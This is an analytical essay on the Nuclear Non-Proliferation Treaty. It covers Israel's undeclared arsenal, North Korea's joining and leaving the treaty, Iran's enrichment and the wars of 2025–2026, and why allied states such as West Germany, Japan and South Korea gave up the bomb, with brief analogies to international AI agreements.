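Egypt is the best example for this argument. It fought Israel repeatedly, signed the NPT in 1968 and never built a bomb. According to an American memo from about the spring of 1969, quoted by Israel National News, every Arab country except Algeria and Saudi Arabia had signed. But Egypt's restraint has other explanations. American intelligence judged in 1963 that Egypt could not produce a weapon in the foreseeable future. Egypt also waited until 1981 to ratify the treaty, two years after making peace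 with Israel. It still refuses to join the ban on chemical weapons, and gives Israel's position on the NPT as a reason.

Israel's silence about its bomb did not stop Iraq, a member of the treaty, from trying to build one. Records captured after the 2003 invasion show that Saddam Hussein privately told officials he wanted a bomb to offset Israel's, which he believed existed even though Israel had not announced it. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, so it was not relying on silence alone to keep its neighbours from getting the bomb.

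Iran is harder to judge. Its leaders revived their nuclear programme during the war with Iraq, so Israel was not the original reason. But in 2006 Robert Gates, about to become defence secretary, told the Senate that Iran was surrounded by nuclear powers, including Israel. Cohen and Burr suggest that Iran may have copied Israel's 1960s approach of moving close to a weapon without testing one.

Israel's silence about its bomb probably made restraint easier for Arab governments that did not want a bomb or could not build one. There is little sign that it changed the minds of governments that wanted one. Saudi Arabia has tolerated Israel's arsenal for half a century, yet its crown prince said in 2023 that if Iran got a bomb, "we will have to get one". Israel's silence might explain the difference, or the Saudis might only fear Iran more.

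### After the wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and Israel and the United States went to war with Iran together in February 2026. During the second war, Iranian missiles targeted Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site. Israel's undeclared arsenal did not deter that conventional attack, though a declared one might not have either.

The war led 30 Democratic members of the House to write to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 4 May 2026, asking what weapons Israel has and when it might use them. They argued that American forces are fighting beside a country whose weapons the US government won't discuss (Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro, 2026). They offered to change American law if acknowledging the weapons would cause legal problems. Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, calls the letter a rare challenge to a long-standing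 policy.

The State Department told the lawmakers to ask Israel, according to Antiwar.com. When Castro pressed Rubio at a hearing in June, Rubio said that "most of the world assesses that they do" have nuclear weapons, but defended the policy of not discussing them. Castro has since called that policy "reckless and dangerous", because the United States might not know what would lead its ally to use a nuclear weapon. In *Time to Stop Pretending Israel Does Not Have Nuclear Weapons*, the arms control analyst Joe Cirincione also calls for an end to the silence.

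Israel's government has shown no sign of changing course. In a speech in July, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu joked about a "textile factory" meeting with the head of Israel's atomic energy commission. A change in American aid might matter more than the argument in Congress. In early November, President Donald Trump said that Israel no longer needed American military aid and that he might stop it at the end of 2026. If he does, Israel will have less to lose by admitting it has the bomb, although it would still want to buy American weapons.

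## Why did North Korea join the treaty and then leave it?

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, apparently to get reactors from the Soviet Union. It later froze its plutonium production for eight years in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Analysts still disagree about whether it would ever have given up the bomb, because the deal collapsed before either side had to make its biggest concession. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in October 2006.

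### Joining for Soviet reactors

North Korea was widely reported to have joined the treaty because Moscow made membership a condition for supplying nuclear power reactors, but the reactors never arrived. This explanation appears in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), an extract from a history of the agency.

Membership constrained North Korea little at first. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea set political conditions and missed the deadline by almost five years. Meanwhile it was building its own reactors, of a type Britain had used in the 1950s to make plutonium for its first warheads. The smallest started up in 1986. So North Korea was already close to producing plutonium when it promised not to make a bomb, and the Soviet offer had rewarded it for signing rather than for complying.

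### What inspectors found in 1992

The safeguards agreement finally took effect on 10 April 1992, after the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea, as the North had demanded. North Korea's first declaration, that May, was surprisingly open. It listed the small reactor, two much larger ones under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant. The first of the larger reactors was due for completion in 1995 and could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

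The North Koreans also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. They said this was all they had, and that they had separated it from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's analysis pointed to several operations, and the waste that the North Koreans supplied did not match the plutonium. North Korea had clearly separated more than it admitted, but inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

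American satellite images then showed two undeclared buildings of a kind used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had tried to hide them with trees and other camouflage. Samples from inside could have narrowed down the missing amount, but North Korea refused access, saying the buildings were military. In a paper circulated by the United Nations (1995), it argued that opening such sites amounted to disarming itself. The IAEA demanded a special inspection. This was the first time it had tried to use its right to visit an undeclared location, and its board endorsed the demand on 25 February 1993.

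### The first withdrawal notice

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It blamed a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the IAEA of bias. Article X requires three months' notice, so the withdrawal would take effect on 12 June. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which voted on 11 May "to invite" it to meet its obligations. China and Pakistan abstained.

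On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it and accept ordinary inspections of the seven sites it had declared. The two disguised buildings stayed closed to inspectors. North Korea had learned that threatening to leave could get the United States to negotiate, and the Council had not penalized it for the threat.

The treaty doesn't say whether a state can suspend a withdrawal. WISE International described two readings in 1993. Western governments held that North Korea was still a member, bound by all its duties. North Korea held that it had left and had suspended the effect of leaving only to talk to the United States. In a letter published by the United Nations (1994), North Korea said that its safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993. It also quoted an American diplomat as saying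 that Washington understood its "unique status". The United States may have meant only to keep the talks going, but North Korea could cite the phrase to support its reading.

In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the small reactor's fuel in such disorder that the IAEA could no longer reconstruct how the reactor had operated. This destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium North Korea had made, and estimates have differed ever since. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that American intelligence judged North Korea had probably built at least one weapon, while outside experts later put its 2001 arsenal at zero.

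On 16 June 1994 the United States proposed sanctions, which North Korea had said would mean war. The Clinton administration came close to bombing the reactor. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang that week and met Kim Il Sung, the country's founder. Carter returned with Kim's offer to halt plutonium production if the United States would consider diplomatic recognition, a promise not to attack, and access to American nuclear power technology. Kim died in July, but his son Kim Jong Il continued the talks.

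### The Agreed Framework as an inducement

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. It addressed several of North Korea's motives by offering energy, a kind of security assurance and a path to recognition. It also ordered the steps so that they required little trust. North Korea would stop its plutonium work immediately, but would not have to open the two disguised buildings until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete. It would receive the reactors' key nuclear parts only after satisfying the IAEA.

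| Promise | Made by | Result by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction | North Korea | Kept for eight years under inspection, then broken |
| Account fully for past plutonium | North Korea | Not yet due, because the new reactors were late |
| Take steps to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea, which banned enrichment | North Korea | Broken by secret enrichment work |
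| Two light-water power reactors, with a target date of 2003 | United States, through a consortium | Years late; workers poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
| Fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year | United States, through the same consortium | Mostly delivered, often late; stopped after November 2002 |
| Easier trade and progress towards diplomatic relations | Both | Some American sanctions lifted in 2000; no diplomatic relations |

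Light-water reactors are less convenient for making weapons plutonium than North Korea's own design, and they would have made the country dependent on imported fuel. Fischer puts their cost at about $4 billion, more than half of it to come from South Korea. Critics in the United States complained that North Korea was being paid to stop something it should never have started, and that other states would copy it. According to Fischer, none of the critics seemed to have a credible alternative.

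The American promises were less firm than they looked. Clinton (1994), in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, pledged to "use the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and interim energy, but he could not spend money that Congress had not approved. Less than three weeks after the signing, his opponents won control of Congress. Oil shipments often ran late because the funding was late.

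The framework also let North Korea keep the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. The fuel was stored under inspection, and the deal put off its removal for at least five years (Congressional Research Service, 2001). If North Korea expelled the inspectors, it could soon turn that fuel into bomb material. An AI agreement that stopped large training runs but left the chips in place would have a similar weakness.

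### The collapse of 2002

North Korea's main secret breach was enriching uranium, with equipment and know-how from A.Q. Khan's network in Pakistan. In 1998 the Clinton administration was already worried about nuclear trade between the two countries, but it kept the plutonium freeze going.

President George W. Bush's administration was more hostile to the deal. In January 2002 Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", and a Pentagon review leaked that March listed it among possible targets for American nuclear weapons. The listing was hard to reconcile with the framework's promise of a formal assurance against nuclear attack. In October an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang about enrichment. The Americans said the North Koreans admitted to it, but North Korea later denied making the admission.

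The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and soon restarted its plutonium work. American suspicions about enrichment were broadly right, since North Korea showed visiting Americans a plant with some 2,000 centrifuges in 2010. But when Washington ended the deal over enrichment, it removed the restraint on plutonium, which was the faster route to a bomb. In 2002, enrichment was probably still years from producing one, whereas the stored fuel was ready for reprocessing.

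### The withdrawal of January 2003

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day. It argued that it needed to give only one day's notice because it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

North Korea's argument that it owed only one more day's notice has a clear weakness, because the notice period gives other governments time to respond, and a state that could suspend its notice and resume it ten years later would deprive them of that time. North Korea had also promised in the Agreed Framework to "remain" a party, which is hard to reconcile with thinking it was already outside the treaty. But even if it owed a full three months' notice from January 2003, that period ended in April. It is hard to say why the withdrawal did not take effect then, unless the notice was defective or a state in breach has no right to leave.

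The treaty's members never decided whether North Korea was still a member. At their meeting in spring 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself, so delegates did not have to vote on the question. The ambiguity has had no visible effect on North Korea, but it lets other governments say that North Korea is still bound by the treaty and avoid conceding that a state can break its obligations and then leave.

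The Security Council did not penalise the withdrawal either. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, and the Council discussed the matter in April but did not act. China, which could veto any penalty, preferred talks. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and also demanded then that North Korea retract its withdrawal. By that time, North Korea had gone almost four years without inspections.

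### Was North Korea ever willing to give up the bomb?

Many American officials concluded that North Korea always meant to build the bomb and negotiated to gain time and aid. Hecker and Serbin reject this view in *Hinge Points*. Siegfried Hecker, the book's main author, directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and visited North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010.

In their account, Kim Il Sung decided in the early 1990s that a long-term relationship with the United States was his country's best chance of survival, because Russia and China seemed to be abandoning it. He wanted to negotiate from strength, and his only leverage was the nuclear programme. North Korea therefore pursued diplomacy and the bomb together, giving priority to one or the other as prospects changed. The United States kept demanding that it choose between them, and abandoned deals that would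 have limited the programme.

Hecker calls the main missed chances, including the collapse of 2002, "hinge points". In September 2005 North Korea signed a joint statement on eliminating its weapons, and the United States promptly issued its own statement that took back important parts. In February 2012 North Korea agreed to stop enrichment at its main site, readmit inspectors and suspend tests in return for food aid. It then tried and failed to launch a satellite, and President Barack Obama's administration abandoned the deal. Hecker considers the technical risk of that launch tiny compared with what the deal would have secured. At the 2019 summit in Hanoi, President Donald Trump rejected a step-by-step exchange that would have started with the closure of important plants.

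The freeze is the best evidence for Hecker's reading. Sigal and von Hippel (2023), in a review of *Hinge Points*, estimate that the two unfinished reactors could have raised plutonium production fifty-fold. North Korea never resumed work on them, even after the deal ended. A government interested only in bombs would have been unlikely to give up that much plutonium for fuel oil and promised reactors that were repeatedly delayed.

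North Korea's insistence on light-water reactors is also hard to explain if it only wanted time. The reactors were too large for its weak electricity grid, and smaller plants would have suited it better. North Korean officials told Hecker that the reactors would show an American commitment to a long relationship, because the United States and its allies would have to keep supplying fuel and services. This may be true, but officials who wanted American concessions had good reason to say it to Hecker, an influential American visitor.

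The evidence for the other reading begins in 1992, before any deal existed, when North Korea hid plutonium from the inspectors. It could not yet accuse the United States of breaking a promise. It later sought enrichment technology while the freeze was in force. It also helped Syria build a reactor suited to making plutonium. Israel bombed that reactor in September 2007, the same year North Korea was disabling its own plants under a new agreement. Hecker inspected the disabling work and found it serious but reversible in less than a year.

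Hecker and Serbin accept that North Korea sometimes talked mainly to buy time, including in the year before its first nuclear test. They also think it attempted a satellite launch in 2009 as a trap for Obama, expecting the condemnation to give it an excuse for a second test. They therefore disagree with the sceptics less than it first appears. Both sides think North Korea kept the option of building a bomb throughout, but they disagree about whether it would have given up that option if offered enough.

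The Agreed Framework would have tested this. Once the new reactors were far enough along, North Korea would have had to open the disguised buildings and account for its plutonium or lose the reactors, but the project ran late and never reached that point. No public records show when Kim Jong Il approved enrichment. Knowing the date would also help, because a decision made before the American delays would look like a plan to cheat, while a later one would look more like insurance.

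North Korea was probably willing to limit its production in exchange for concessions, and it kept to one such limit for years. There is much less evidence that it would have traded away its last means of making a bomb. After 2001, the United States often treated limits on production as worthless because they did not guarantee that North Korea would give up that last means, and by Hecker's count North Korea went from no weapons to almost fifty in about twenty years.

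### What North Korea says now

A deal for complete disarmament looks much less likely today. In September 2022 North Korea passed a law on its nuclear forces, which Kim Jong Un said made its nuclear status irreversible. In 2023 it wrote its nuclear policy into the constitution. According to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026), a further revision in March 2026, which the government published online in November, widened Kim's authority over the weapons and dropped the goal of reunification with South Korea.

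Its diplomats have repeated the position at the United Nations. In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Kim Son-gyong said his country would never give up its nuclear programme. A year later he said its nuclear status had been permanently fixed "both physically and legally", according to The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026). In June 2026 Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, called that status a "line of no retreat". A week later the government described denuclearisation as an "irreversibly finalised matter", according to AFP's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026).

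Kim could repeal these laws, since he controls the parliament that passed them. Hecker and Serbin argued in 2023 that nobody knew whether he would ever give up his weapons, "and likely, neither does he". But public vows make a retreat more embarrassing, and North Korea now has far more to give up. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, puts the arsenal at roughly 60 to 100 weapons, with material for another 7 to 18 each year. North Korean officials have also pointed to Libya, whose leader gave up his nuclear programme and later lost power and his life.

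North Korea also needs American recognition less than it did in 1994. It has a treaty with Russia that Han describes as a military alliance in all but name, and China accounted for 98 per cent of its official trade in 2025, according to ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026). At a summit in Beijing on 1 December 2026, President Xi Jinping promised Kim Jong Un closer economic cooperation and did not publicly mention the nuclear programme. Kim Bo-kyoung's *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Seoul was asked afterwards whether Beijing now accepted North Korea as a nuclear power, and cited its ambassador's recent statement that the NPT's authority "must be upheld".

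## Why has Iran strained the treaty without leaving it?

Iran is still a member of the NPT, but it has hidden nuclear work from inspectors and enriched uranium almost to weapons grade. Since June 2025 it has also kept inspectors away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed that month. It is the main example of hedging, and, unlike North Korea, it has so far only threatened to leave.

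### The claimed right to enrich

Iran's government says Article IV gives it a right to enrich uranium. The article does not mention enrichment. Many members share Iran's reading, but American governments have usually denied that the article creates such a specific right. In December 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching, and Iran rejected the order.

Iran has had little civil use for the uranium it enriches. Bushehr, its only working power reactor, runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Iranian officials answer that foreign suppliers have failed them before. A German company abandoned Bushehr after the 1979 revolution, and Iran never received uranium from a French enrichment plant in which it had bought a stake. The complaint is fair, but it supports stockpiling reactor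 fuel more than enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

### What Iran hid

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret sites, an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran had bought its centrifuge designs from A.Q. Khan's network. Keeping the unfinished Natanz plant secret did not by itself break the rules Iran then followed. Under those rules, a state did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). But inspectors found that Iran had failed to declare uranium it imported from China in 1991, and had secretly used uranium to test centrifuges.

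In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003. It found that some work continued until 2009, but that Iran never got beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. Iran denies ever having had a weapons programme. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents, which pointed to further undeclared sites. Inspectors found traces of uranium at some of them, and Iran's failure to explain those traces has been central to its dispute with the agency since 2019.

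Iran has been more open with inspectors when it feared the consequences of refusing them. It signed the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections, in December 2003, when its secret nuclear work had just come to light and American troops occupied neighbouring Iraq. It applied the protocol until February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. In 2009 the American, French and British leaders revealed another hidden enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow.

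### Reasons to stop short of a bomb

Deterrence was probably Iran's strongest motive when it revived its nuclear programme during the war with Iraq. The halt to most of its weapons work in 2003 also fits a security motive. The American invasion of Iraq removed Saddam Hussein, Iran's old enemy, but put a much stronger one on its border, and a secret bomb project might have given Washington a reason to invade Iran next. Halting most of the weapons work while keeping the enrichment plants lowered that danger and preserved the option of building a bomb.

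Status and domestic politics better explain why Iran would not give up enrichment. Its leaders present the programme as proof that the country can master advanced technology without foreign permission, and celebrate a national nuclear technology day each April. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, elected in 2005, made enrichment a patriotic cause. His successor, Hassan Rouhani, negotiated limits on the programme to get relief from sanctions, and rivals attacked him for conceding too much.

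Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also issued a religious decree against nuclear weapons. The decree is weak evidence on its own, because he could revise it. But American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not restarted the programme he suspended in 2003. They also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

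### The deal of 2015

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The negotiators measured success largely by breakout time, which here meant the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, not the longer time it would need to build one.

| | Before the deal | Limit under the deal | By June 2025 |
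|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20 per cent, until early 2014 | 3.67 per cent for 15 years | 60 per cent |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, containing about 203 kg of uranium, for 15 years | About 9,875 kg of uranium |
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 5,060 of an early model enriching, for ten years | Thousands of faster models as well |
| Breakout time | Two to three months | About a year | Probably less than a week, by an American estimate |

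Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete and applied the Additional Protocol again. In return it got relief from sanctions on its oil and banks, and access to money frozen abroad. This was a bigger inducement than reactors or fuel would have been, because sanctions were seriously damaging Iran's economy.

Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and that the deal left out Iran's missiles. Defenders replied that Iran would still be bound by the NPT after the limits ended, and that a year's warning was much better than two or three months.

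### A promise the next president could cancel

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. He restored American sanctions, which also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. The European governments stayed in the deal but could not persuade their companies to risk sanctions, so Iran lost most of the deal's economic benefit.

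Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the nuclear deal "with the stroke of a pen". The deal was a political commitment that President Barack Obama never submitted to the Senate, where he lacked the votes to ratify a treaty. When President Joe Biden tried to revive it in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden had no power to give. Bill Clinton's 1994 promises to North Korea had a similar weakness.

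A ratified treaty would have been harder to abandon, but presidents have left treaties too. The more useful lesson may be that the two sides had unequal remedies when the other stopped complying. If Iran cheated, any of the other parties could bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto, through a procedure called snapback. Iran's only real remedy if the United States left was to break the limits itself. An AI agreement that offered access to chips or markets in exchange for restraint would have the same weakness if one government could cut off the access at will.

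Trump's withdrawal from the deal removed Iran's main reason to keep the limits, but it does not explain everything Iran did afterwards. Iran chose to raise its enrichment level to 60 per cent while Biden was negotiating to restore the deal. It probably wanted leverage, and it was also responding to the sabotage and the assassination of its leading nuclear scientist in November 2020.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of sanctions

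On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, citing "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

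The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In response, Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency replied that Iran could not lawfully suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. On 9 September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps to bring the inspectors back.

Britain, France and Germany had already triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on 28 August. Their power to do so would expire on 18 October, and they had offered to postpone the step if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The sanctions returned on 28 September, along with the Security Council's old order to stop enriching uranium, although Russia and China called the step invalid.

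Iran never carried out the Cairo agreement and formally ended it on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information. Iranian officials said the country had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage to its plants, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that the uranium enriched to 60 per cent had probably survived.

### The war of 2026

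The IAEA tried again in January 2026, warning Iran that without access the agency could not conclude that all the declared material was still in peaceful use. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, was there to advise on verification.

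On 28 February, two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked again. The strikes killed Khamenei and other leaders and hit some nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, an important route for oil exports. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), a ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. They had until 17 August to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but missed the deadline.

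The war soon led an Iranian legislator to propose leaving the NPT. The bill, introduced on 28 March, would also repeal the law that carried out the 2015 deal and seek new nuclear agreements with partner countries. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, reports that parliament had not met in person since the war began, and that the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, could veto the bill. A spokesman for parliament's national security commission said that membership "has had no benefit for us". Yet Iran also submitted five working papers for the treaty's next review conference.

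### One sentence at the Review Conference

The conference opened in New York on 27 April, less than three weeks into a ceasefire. The United States immediately objected to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. Later drafts of the final document included the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

The sentence added little in law, since Article II already forbids Iran to make or acquire nuclear weapons. But it singled out Iran, and the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning the attacks on Iran's safeguarded sites. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the Americans insisted on keeping the sentence and that Iran refused to accept it. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put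 the document forward.

Viet called the wording on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure but said other parts of the text had also caused trouble. The five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament, and many other members were unhappy with what remained. Agreement on Iran might therefore have produced a final document, but a weak one. The next review conference is in 2031.

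### What the IAEA cannot verify

On 10 June 2026 the IAEA's board regretted that Iran had still not corrected its non-compliance. On 9 September it voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to ask Grossi to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The board had last done so 20 years earlier. ABC News reported that the board acted because Iran had failed to cooperate over the uranium traces at undeclared sites, a dispute that began well before the bombing.

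The referral added little pressure, because the UN sanctions had already returned and Russia or China could veto new ones. Iran's foreign ministry called the resolution "fundamentally irrelevant" and blamed the attacks for any non-compliance.

The agency's report of 13 November still estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms on the day the first strikes began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms before then and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. The stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA's guidelines call for inspectors to check such material every month, but they have not seen it since the strikes. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting on 19 November.

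Some of the uranium is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, where the agency has seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) infers that the agency fears Iran may be moving uranium towards that plant. Vehicle traffic at a tunnel entrance doesn't show whether this is happening, and inspectors have had no access to any of the bombed sites.

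Iran told the agency in November that talks on inspections could not proceed while Trump was threatening further attacks, but it affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed. It has kept admitting inspectors to Bushehr, most recently from 12 to 15 September.

### Did membership bring the attacks?

*Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, argues that the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's inspected sites showed that the safeguards system had failed. Iran had accepted inspections. Israel has the bomb and never joined the treaty, and the United States was one of the treaty's original sponsors. Nobody bombed India, Pakistan or Israel to stop them from getting a bomb. North Korea left the treaty, tested a weapon and has not been attacked since. Israel's earlier targets, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, were both members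 of the treaty.

The opposing argument is that Iran brought the attacks on itself by hiding sites, failing to explain the uranium traces and enriching far beyond its civil needs. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil also enrich uranium as members of the treaty, and nobody has bombed their plants. None of them has Iran's record of concealment or a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent with no convincing civilian use. This seems to refute the claim that membership itself brought the attacks. The countries attacked were hostile to Israel and seemed to be moving towards a bomb, but did not yet have one.

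Inspections may have helped the attackers choose targets, because Iran had to declare its plants and their contents. The effect was probably small, since outsiders had exposed both Natanz and Fordow while they were still secret.

Iran's narrower complaint, that membership did not protect it, is stronger. The treaty never promised protection, but IAEA members had declared in past resolutions that attacks on peaceful nuclear sites violate international law, which did not stop the strikes. Iran had also stayed within the limits of the 2015 deal for three years and lost the benefits anyway. Concealment also doesn't explain why the second war began two days after a round of talks. Another government could reasonably conclude that cooperating with inspectors offers little safety to a state with powerful enemies.

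Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said in November that blaming Iran for the loss of inspections reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He has a reasonable argument for the period since June 2025, because inspectors were working at the enrichment plants until Israel attacked. But Iran had already ended the wider inspections in 2021. It also has the uranium and could account for it, regardless of who caused the breakdown.

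### Why Iran is still a member

Leaving the treaty would gain Iran less than it appears to, because Iran has already shut inspectors out of the sites that matter most. As a member, it can still claim the right to enrich and complain that others attacked safeguarded facilities. It can also lawfully buy Russian fuel for Bushehr. Leaving would end that, because Article III forbids members to supply reactor fuel without safeguards, and Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only while it belongs to the treaty. The need for fuel may explain why inspections have continued only at Bushehr, although Iran has not said so.

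Withdrawal would also be dangerous. Israel and the United States would probably treat the three months' notice as a sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb. When North Korea left, it could threaten Seoul with artillery, and it bordered China. Iran has missiles and can close the Strait of Hormuz, but these did not prevent two attacks. Iran might also lose support from Russia and China, which opposed the return of UN sanctions but have their own reasons to want the treaty to last.

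Iran can get some of the benefit of withdrawing by threatening to do it, and once it left, it could no longer use that threat to discourage another attack. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said in September that whether Iran withdrew would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). He said Iran still observed Khamenei's decree against nuclear weapons, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the future". By 1 November he was saying Iran could leave if fighting resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

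Some of the reasons to stay have weakened. The return of UN sanctions removed one penalty that might have deterred withdrawal, and Khamenei, who had suspended the weapons programme, has died. In November members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, joined the calls to reconsider membership. The withdrawal bills are formally registered and await the leaders' decision. RIA Novosti reported that Ebrahim Azizi, who heads parliament's national security commission, promised in late November that parliament would act urgently once the leaders agreed.

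The leaders had announced no such decision by early December. Trump said on 1 December that the United States was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran (Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). In an interview reported on 6 December, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran was ready for war or talks and that "the path of diplomacy is not closed". American voters had turned against Trump's party in November, partly over the war, which makes another attack less likely for now. If Rezaei meant his condition, withdrawal is also less likely.

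## Why did other states with similar motives accept the treaty?

India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and Iran all had dangerous rivals, and most of them complained of unfair treatment. These five cases alone cannot show that threats and grievances make states refuse, because the states that accepted may have had them too. To avoid this selection problem, we also need to look at states that had a motive or the means to build a bomb and gave it up.

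Selection also makes the treaty's own effect hard to measure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that governments chose whether to join, and that some joined gladly because they had never wanted a bomb. Few members have built one, but this doesn't show how many would have built one without the treaty.

### States under American protection

West Germany had the strongest protection of any American ally and still looked for a way to get nuclear weapons. In 1957 and 1958 it negotiated secretly with France and Italy about producing them together. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that American protection alone was not enough to stop this, because German leaders could never be sure it would last. They gave up the effort after the United States threatened to abandon them if they continued and promised to keep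 protecting them if they stopped. German leaders complained bitterly about the treaty, and former chancellor Konrad Adenauer compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry, but West Germany signed in November 1969.

Japan had a nuclear-armed neighbour after China's test in 1964. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked the United States for a promise of protection and received it within months. Memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also made a Japanese bomb very unpopular at home. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 with a statement objecting that it discriminated between states, and did not ratify it until 1976.

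South Korea's military government began seriously pursuing nuclear weapons after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions in 1971. It tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened the alliance and the financing of South Korea's power reactors, and the sale collapsed in early 1976. South Korea had ratified the treaty in 1975, while it was still trying to buy the plant.

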